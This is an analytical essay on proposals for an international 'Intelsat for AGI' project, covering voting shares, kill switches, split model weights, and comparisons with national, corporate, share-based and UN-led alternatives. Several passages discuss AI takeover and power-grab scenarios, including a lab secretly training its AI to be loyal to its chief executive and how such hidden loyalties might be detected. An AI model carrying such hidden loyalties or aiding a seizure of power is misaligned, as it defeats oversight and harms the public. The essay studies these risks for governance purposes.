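Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity, but companies and individuals with equity would have none. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on a board of governors. The eight smaller founders would average less than 2% each, so New Zealand might not qualify for a seat if their shares depended on the size of their economies.

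The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Half the computing power would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. Members would need the project's approval to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project, and would have to let the project verify that these models could not meaningfully automate AI research. MAGIC would ban outside work above its ceiling, whereas this project could license it.

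A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably respected the same limit and did not attack members. In return it would get a share of the profits, access to some of the models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Non-members that did not meet these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

### What the votes add up to

The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to pass every ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The other countries would have only 48% of the votes between them, so the United States could veto any major decision.

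Whether it would need anyone else's votes is less clear. The United States and the eight other founders would have 67% together, just over two thirds, so without support from newer members it would need virtually all of them. That assumes every share carries a vote. But shares that companies buy carry none, and presumably neither do shares that nobody has bought yet. The 10% for countries in good standing may not either, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. Forethought does not work through these cases, but they change the result:

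| Who holds votes | US share of votes | Could the US reach two thirds alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All shares, with countries buying the whole 23% | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Founders only | 77.6% | Yes |

The United States would have two thirds of the votes if 22% of the equity carried no votes. This would happen if companies bought all of the 23% to be sold. The United States might also have two thirds when the project opened, since the project would sell those shares gradually and might not have sold any by then. If the 10% for countries in good standing carried no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 percentage points.

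In those cases the only voting check on the United States would be the rule that two thirds of the founders must agree. This check is substantial because six of the nine founders would have to approve. The Five Eyes would need the vote of at least one of the four chip countries, and those four could block a major decision together.

The draft treaty leaves this rule out. It requires only two thirds of the votes for a major decision, and the note's footnotes don't explain the difference. MacAskill may have forgotten the rule in a rough draft, and adding one sentence would fix the problem. As the text stands, though, the United States could begin with enough votes to amend the treaty by itself and remove any other protection its allies had negotiated.

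The draft's list of major decisions covers the choice of AI company, the release of models and their weights, constraints on a model's "constitution" (the written principles that developers train it to follow), and whether a country is in good standing. It does not cover budgets, which needed allied votes under Intelsat's interim rules, or permission for a member to train a large model outside the project. The United States could apparently use an ordinary majority to refuse that permission to a Japanese company or grant it to an American one. COMSAT also had to give Intelsat's members information, and the draft gives the founders no comparable right.

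Enforcing the rules also counts as a major decision, so the United States could veto any penalty against itself. The allies could restrain it only through controls that don't require a vote.

### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill proposes two such controls, both meant to stop the United States from taking over the data centers once the project has built AGI.

Under the first, the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The note doesn't specify whether one leader could shut them all down or several would have to act together. The 30% threshold in the multi-sovereign deterrence proposal was meant to settle this question. If any founder could act alone, New Zealand could halt the project during a trade dispute. If most founders had to agree, they might act too slowly in an emergency.

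MacAskill admits in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". He offers a milder version, in which each founder owns a fixed share of the chips and can destroy its own chips if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. The allies could then shrink the project, but they could not stop it if the United States owned most of the chips.

The second control concerns the weights. The project would encrypt them and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests a method called Shamir's secret sharing. With nine founders and a threshold of six, it would work roughly like this:

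1. A computer picks a random curve, a polynomial of degree five, and stores the decryption key as the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis.
2. It gives each founder a different point on the curve.
3. Any six founders can put their points together, reconstruct the curve and read off the key.
4. Five founders learn nothing, because a curve through their points could cross the axis anywhere.

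The mathematics is sound, but it protects stored weights better than weights in use. A data center normally has to decrypt a model to run it, so a government that seized a site during a training run might find usable weights in the machines' memory, unless the chips themselves protected them. MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible".

The draft treaty provides for half the computing power to be in the United States, but it omits all three safeguards, including the kill switches and the split weights, that would stop Washington from controlling the project outright.

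### Why the United States and its allies might join

MacAskill acknowledges that the plan would let the United States "entrench its dominance in AI". Its allies would also share the cost, which could matter a great deal because he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The United States would gain foreign researchers who might otherwise not want to help one country become all-powerful, and some American researchers might be more willing to join and accept strict security. The project could also secure first claim on advanced chips and keep them from rivals.

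Besides making offers, the allies could threaten to withhold the machines that make chips, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI, or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. They could also start a competing program, as four European countries did with Airbus to keep Boeing from dominating the airliner market. MacAskill even mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centers and war.

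He acknowledges that these threats are far-fetched at present, but thinks governments might behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that a country without it could lose all its power. He also argues that the threats need not be very credible, because the plan asks so little of the United States. But asking for so little also makes the plan a weaker check on American power. To get stronger protections, such as kill switches that work, the allies would need to make stronger threats.

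The allies should have more bargaining power than the Europeans had over Intelsat in 1964, although that might also slow the negotiations. Hadshar and MacAskill point out that in the 1960s the United States needed allies to provide radio frequencies and ground stations but could make the satellites without them. AI depends on the Dutch company ASML for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan's TSMC for the chips. Some of the bargaining power therefore belongs to Taiwan, which would not be a founder.

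The allies' alternative is probably an American project in which they have no vote, so even a 2% share and a seat on the board could be worth having. MacAskill suggests that they form a coalition before approaching Washington, as the Europeans did over Intelsat. Eight governments that have already agreed on their demands are harder to win over one at a time.

The allies would also be promised better terms later. Like Intelsat's first treaty, the AGI treaty would be temporary, and members would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. In 1964, however, the United States was willing to give up later influence for early control because everyone expected its lead to shrink. An AGI project might increase the American lead, and the 2025 report concedes that the United States might then refuse the same trade. Intelsat's interim treaty also guaranteed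 that all parties could help shape general policy under its successor. The AGI draft sets no terms for the replacement, which members could end up negotiating years after the project achieved AGI.

### Objections and the proposal's answers

Most of the world's people would have no representation among the founders. MacAskill concedes that the membership is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep a single country from making all the decisions, because he thinks the United States would refuse a smaller share. He may be right about that, but the 10% for countries in good standing looks more like compensation than representation, and the project could take it away by ruling that a country had broken the rules.

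Military uses are a problem for the Intelsat comparison. American export controls made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from military satellite programs, and AGI would have far more military value, from intelligence analysis to weapons research. In 2025, Forethought proposed limiting full access to a few close allies and offering other members less. It also hoped that AI might eventually help to verify that nobody was using the project's models for military purposes. The problem was easier for Intelsat because armed forces could run separate satellite systems for secret communications. If the 10^27 FLOP limit applied to armed forces too, the Pentagon could not train its own large model without the project's permission. Exempting the Pentagon would give the United States a second AGI program that its allies could not see.

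Some readers of the 2026 note saw a worse danger. They thought a US-led project that had eliminated its competitors looked like an ideal setting for a power grab. Wiblin, a podcast host, raised this with MacAskill in an interview that February. MacAskill agreed that there was "a huge tension" and called it the main worry about such a project. Part of his answer was that the member countries would write the AI's constitution together, and they would all have an interest in preventing the AI from helping anyone turn the United States into a dictatorship.

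The draft treaty includes a version of this idea. The constraints on the constitution should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, and setting them is a major decision. Under the draft's voting rule, an American president who wanted a loyal AI might not need to persuade any other government, whereas a rule that required six founders to agree would mean persuading five.

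## Whether several governments check power better than one government or competing companies

An international AGI project could be more accountable than one alternative and less accountable than another. In his note for Forethought, MacAskill compares it with three: an AGI project run by the US government, private companies under regulation, and a global project led by the United Nations. He sees the trade-offs roughly like this:

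| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| US government project | Limits on any one country's power; more legitimacy; a likelier deal on sharing benefits; perhaps a longer lead, with time to pause | More bureaucracy, which could cause delay or incompetence; weaker security |
| Regulated private companies | A likelier monopoly, so less racing; better security | Concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
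| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less risk of Security Council stalemate | Less legitimacy; less chance of including China |

MacAskill prefers the international project on balance, but he thinks it would be less likely to concentrate power than an American project and more likely to do so than private companies. His account therefore supports the claim that it would be more accountable than a national project, but casts doubt on whether it would be more accountable than well-regulated companies.

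### Against a single government

MacAskill gives two reasons why a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any one of its members. Each government fears losing power to the others, so it will demand checks before it joins. And few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is unlikely to have a majority that does.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model of this. If the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of being authoritarian or worse, then a project run by one leader has a 20% chance of an attempt to make it autocratic. If four leaders all had to agree, the chance would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%.

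Intelsat for AGI would need a slightly longer calculation, because MacAskill's main proposal requires six of the nine founders to approve a major decision, and the United States could veto it. Take an invented figure of 10% for the chance that any one founder would back a particular abuse, and assume that each decides independently:

1. The United States backs the abuse with a probability of 10%.
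2. At least five of the other eight must join it. There are 56 ways to choose five governments from eight, so the chance of exactly five is 56 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9³, or about 0.041%. Adding the cases of six, seven and eight brings it to about 0.043%.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 0.004%, or one chance in 23,000.

That is a spectacular improvement on 10%, and most of it comes from the assumption of independence.

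Governments often change together. A war scare, a terrorist attack or a panic about China's progress would affect all nine governments at once. Each government's average chance is still 10% if a crisis raises it to 60% one time in twenty and it is otherwise a little over 7%. The chance of abuse is then about 1.8%, some 400 times higher than before. This is still much lower than the 10% for a single government, so correlation weakens the argument for a coalition but doesn't defeat it.

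It is hard to know how closely politics in the founding countries would shift together. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's note worried that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. Voters might then treat national elections as a contest over the AGI project, and the same faction could win in several countries. The polling evidence is mixed. *Representative Democracy Remains a Popular Ideal* (Wike, Fetterolf and colleagues, 2024) found that support for a strong leader who can ignore parliament and the courts had risen since 2017 in eight of 22 countries. Among the six prospective founders with earlier figures, support had risen in Germany and South Korea but not in Britain, Canada, Japan or the Netherlands.

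The founders would also influence one another. Most of the eight smaller ones rely on American military protection, so a US president who needed five more votes could press them quite hard.

The president would not need other governments' agreement for ordinary decisions, so the chance of abuse would be the same as if the United States acted alone. Those decisions may include larger training runs, which the draft treaty does not list as major, although training would have to follow a safety policy approved by two thirds of the votes. The draft also omits the founders' rule, so the president might not need their agreement for major decisions either.

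A voting rule also would not stop a US president from sending soldiers to seize the American data centers. The coalition argument therefore depends on the kill switches and split model weights at least as much as on how votes are divided.

Requiring many votes also makes a coalition less likely to act when there is danger. Suppose a model is behaving alarmingly, and each founder has a 70% chance of recognizing the threat and voting to stop. If stopping required votes from the United States and five other founders, the coalition would stop only about 56% of the time, even if they all voted independently. A single government would stop 70% of the time. A project should therefore require many votes to go ahead and few to stop, as the proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence does.

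### Against private companies

MacAskill and Hadshar start their argument against private control with the extreme possibility that the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence, which whoever controlled the project could use to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and sabotage any rival. They call this speculative but think it likely enough to matter when choosing who should build AGI.

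A company would be badly suited to being a de facto world government. Its governance rules were "not designed to govern political power", and nobody has tested them for that purpose. The company might align its AI with the chief executive, who would then be close to a dictator. If it aligned the AI with its formal rules, the chief executive might outwit, collude with or ignore the board. Even if the rules held, the largest shareholders would control the de facto world government.

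Yet MacAskill and Hadshar also consider a company the least likely developer to become a world government. The government of the country where it is based has far more force than the company does, and can monitor it or take it over. No one has comparable power over the US government. Other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, but such threats work less well against a coalition that already includes the countries that make the equipment. A coalition would thus add checks inside the project but remove some outside it. MacAskill and Hadshar concede in a footnote that governments have fewer checks on them than companies do.

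The two halves of the note conflict, though less than they first seem to. The main check on an American AGI company is the American government. If the government took the company over, the result would be a national project, which MacAskill and Hadshar expect would be hasty and leave out the allies. Citizens can rely on the state to restrain the company only if something else restrains the state. Democratic elections and courts do this fairly well now, but as another reader of the note pointed out, nobody has tested them with officials who could seize so much power so quickly.

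In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that several competing companies are a better check than one because they can watch each other. If a laboratory secretly trained its AI to serve the laboratory's boss, experts at rival laboratories would be best able to notice and would have a motive to tell everyone. Merging the laboratories would remove both the independent experts and the motive.

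A single Western project would concentrate power in other ways too. It could keep its best models to itself, whereas competing companies have to sell theirs to keep up, so the rest of the world ends up better equipped. It would also probably be closer to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one AI project than to each of several. A well-designed project could license its models to many companies and limit its own legal powers. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such limits would last, because the project could drop them once it was powerful enough, whereas companies would lose business if they stopped competing.

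Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. A single project would reduce racing among Western companies, but it might also provoke China to speed up and try harder to steal the model weights. They say they could be wrong if, for instance, only a single project could protect its weights, or if regulation failed to slow the companies down. They think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than which one is chosen.

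They had in mind a project closely tied to the US government, so only some of their case applies to a project with nine governments. The eight allies would be independent of the White House, unlike a US agency. They could also send their own experts to look for hidden loyalties, which would replace some of the scrutiny that rival laboratories provide. But the allies would need a right to inspect the models, which the Intelsat draft does not give them, and enough experts who did not already work for the project. They would also own shares in the project, so New Zealand, for example, would lower the value of its own investment by exposing a scandal, while a rival company might win customers by doing so.

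An international project would remove rivals almost as completely as a national one if its members banned outside work, as MAGIC would, or refused to license it, as Intelsat for AGI could. To keep some of the benefit of competition, Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the central project to initial training and safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have capable models of their own, and engineers who understood them well enough to notice if something was wrong.

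### Selling shares in the project

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes giving foreigners a say through stock markets rather than a treaty. One or more ordinary corporations would build AGI, people and governments everywhere could buy shares, and the host government would regulate the work. Bostrom considers this close to the present situation and leaves open whether there should be one company or many.

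In his example, "AGI Corp" is an American company with three classes of shares, carrying one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the first class. The others might go to citizens of countries that accept rules for responsible AI, or to founders and other key parties. No country could own more than, say, 20%. The US government would promise not to nationalize the company, and some data centers would be abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign governments could also hold keys to a remote switch that would let two thirds of them together, but no single country, shut the data centers down.

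Bostrom argues that global share ownership would be fairer than American nationalization, which would give 4.2% of the world's people all of the ownership and influence. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for an American national project, even if every American had an equal stake in it.

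Bostrom does not do this calculation for an international project, but the same method can be applied to one. If only the nine founders of Intelsat for AGI held votes, and each government's votes were divided equally among its citizens, the figure would be about 0.94. By this measure, adding eight allies moves the project about a third to a half of the way from nationalization to Bostrom's model.

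Equality of ownership is a poor guide to accountability, though. A pensioner in Kenya who holds a few dollars of AGI Corp through an index fund makes ownership slightly more equal but has no practical influence over the board. Bostrom acknowledges that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. If founders received the shares with 1,000 votes each, they might control AGI Corp while owning little of it.

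Bostrom's better argument concerns what he calls a dual veto. AGI Corp could go ahead only if both its board and its regulator agreed, whereas a nationalized project needs only the government's approval. An abuse would therefore require the board and the regulator to collude. Shareholders could also vote, foreign governments could sue in American courts if the company neglected a legal duty to the public, and stock market rules would force some disclosure and protect whistleblowers. These institutions already exist and have long records, while the council of an international AGI project does not yet exist. However, Bostrom weakens the argument from stock market rules by suggesting that a company might list its shares in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda to reduce its disclosure duties.

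Readers objected that the model would hand a fortune to founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous, and that profit can lead companies to act against the public, as it did in the tobacco industry. Bostrom replied that governments could tax the largest gains and ban harmful products, and that officials and heads of charities abuse their positions too. His reply seems fair but incomplete. In the version with a single company, the government would help AGI Corp by obstructing or merging its competitors. It would then have a large stake in the company's success, so the two holders of the dual veto would have less reason to disagree.

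Bostrom's model has a clear advantage for accountability over Intelsat for AGI, because wealthy and influential Americans who owned shares would have a personal reason to resist a government seizure. No foreign ally could match their influence in American politics. The model's clear disadvantage is that foreign governments would be minority shareholders in a company under American law, which Congress could change. Under a treaty, the United States would at least have to break a promise to other states to change the terms.

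### Against a project led by the United Nations

A UN-led project would have a better claim to act for humanity than any group of nine countries, and MacAskill accepts that it would be more legitimate. His main objection is that it will not happen, because the United States would have to give up a great deal of power. If campaigners insisted on a global democracy, the United States might end up building AGI alone. Bostrom adds that a project with staff from nearly 200 countries would struggle to keep its secrets.

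MacAskill also wants to avoid deadlock in the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a decision. Deadlock hinders a project that has to move quickly, but it can protect people from abuse. A Chinese veto would restrain the United States more reliably than a Canadian veto would. Their own vetoes would also protect China and the United States from punishment.

MacAskill and Hadshar also argue that full global representation would add little to the diversity of moral views among those who shape the future. Moving from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This argument is much less reassuring about accountability, because the seven billion people left out would live with the project's decisions and have no forum in which to question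 them.

They reject equal votes for each country because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. They also reject votes that follow population, since a country with AGI might multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to take control. Fixing the shares at today's populations would avoid both problems, but the obstacle is again whether the United States would accept the result, which would be about 4% of the votes.

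MacAskill and Hadshar warn that a global democracy might choose authoritarian rule. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the eight countries they consider likely to join an AGI project, the figure was 31%.

The survey is almost certainly the one that Wike and colleagues ran for the Pew Research Center in 2023. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives 31% as the median across all 24 countries, with a range from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. It does not give the 64% figure. MacAskill and Hadshar probably weighted the countries by population. India has roughly two fifths of the people in the surveyed countries, so it alone would supply about 35 of the 64 percentage points. Their 31% for the safe countries may also be a weighted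 average that happens to match Pew's median. They should have explained the calculation, because a reader who looks up the survey will find 31% given for the whole group.

The contrast between rich democracies and other countries is real, but a preference expressed in a survey is weak evidence that a coup is likely. A median of 77% in the same survey called representative democracy a good system, so many people must have approved of both democracy and authoritarian rule. When Pew asked people what would improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it. Authoritarian rule also has support in the likely member countries. Among Britons with below-median incomes, 47% supported rule by a strong leader or the military.

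Other polling suggests that a global institution could attract support if people knew its purpose. Ghassim and Pauli's *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?* surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. It found majority opposition only when the question did not specify the kind of world government and the analysis weighted countries equally. EJIL: Talk!'s *New Oxford/Dublin research* reports overwhelming support in various countries for a democratic world government that would tackle problems such as climate change. A UN project that answered to appointed diplomats would not be the kind of institution those respondents supported.

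### What citizens could control

The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any international organization could be democratic. In a 1999 essay, *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?*, he argued that as a political unit grows, each citizen has less influence over it and must delegate more. Citizens already struggle to control their own country's foreign policy because it is usually complicated and remote from their lives. An international body is even more remote, and lacks the parties, elections and shared public debate that make control possible at home. Dahl thought such bodies could be worth having, but that people should see them as systems of bargaining among officials and count the loss of democracy against them.

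Robert Keohane, Stephen Macedo and Andrew Moravcsik disagreed in *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009). They argued that democracy requires protection from powerful factions, rights for minorities and well-informed debate as well as direct popular control, and that international bodies can strengthen the first three inside their member countries. For example, a trade agreement can stop a well-connected industry from winning tariffs that most citizens would pay for.

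Dahl's account fits a secretive AGI project better. If the board's decisions were classified, German voters could not judge what their representative on it had done, and their members of parliament might know little more. The secrecy MAGIC's planners want would also prevent the public debate that Keohane and his colleagues expect international bodies to improve. Their argument suits an inspectorate that publishes its findings, or a project that lets outsiders read its AI's constitution and check that the model follows it.

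But their case still partly holds if the project is kept secret from voters, because allied governments with a veto could stop an American faction from turning the AI against Americans. A secret national project might have no such check. As Bostrom notes, only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after Roosevelt died.
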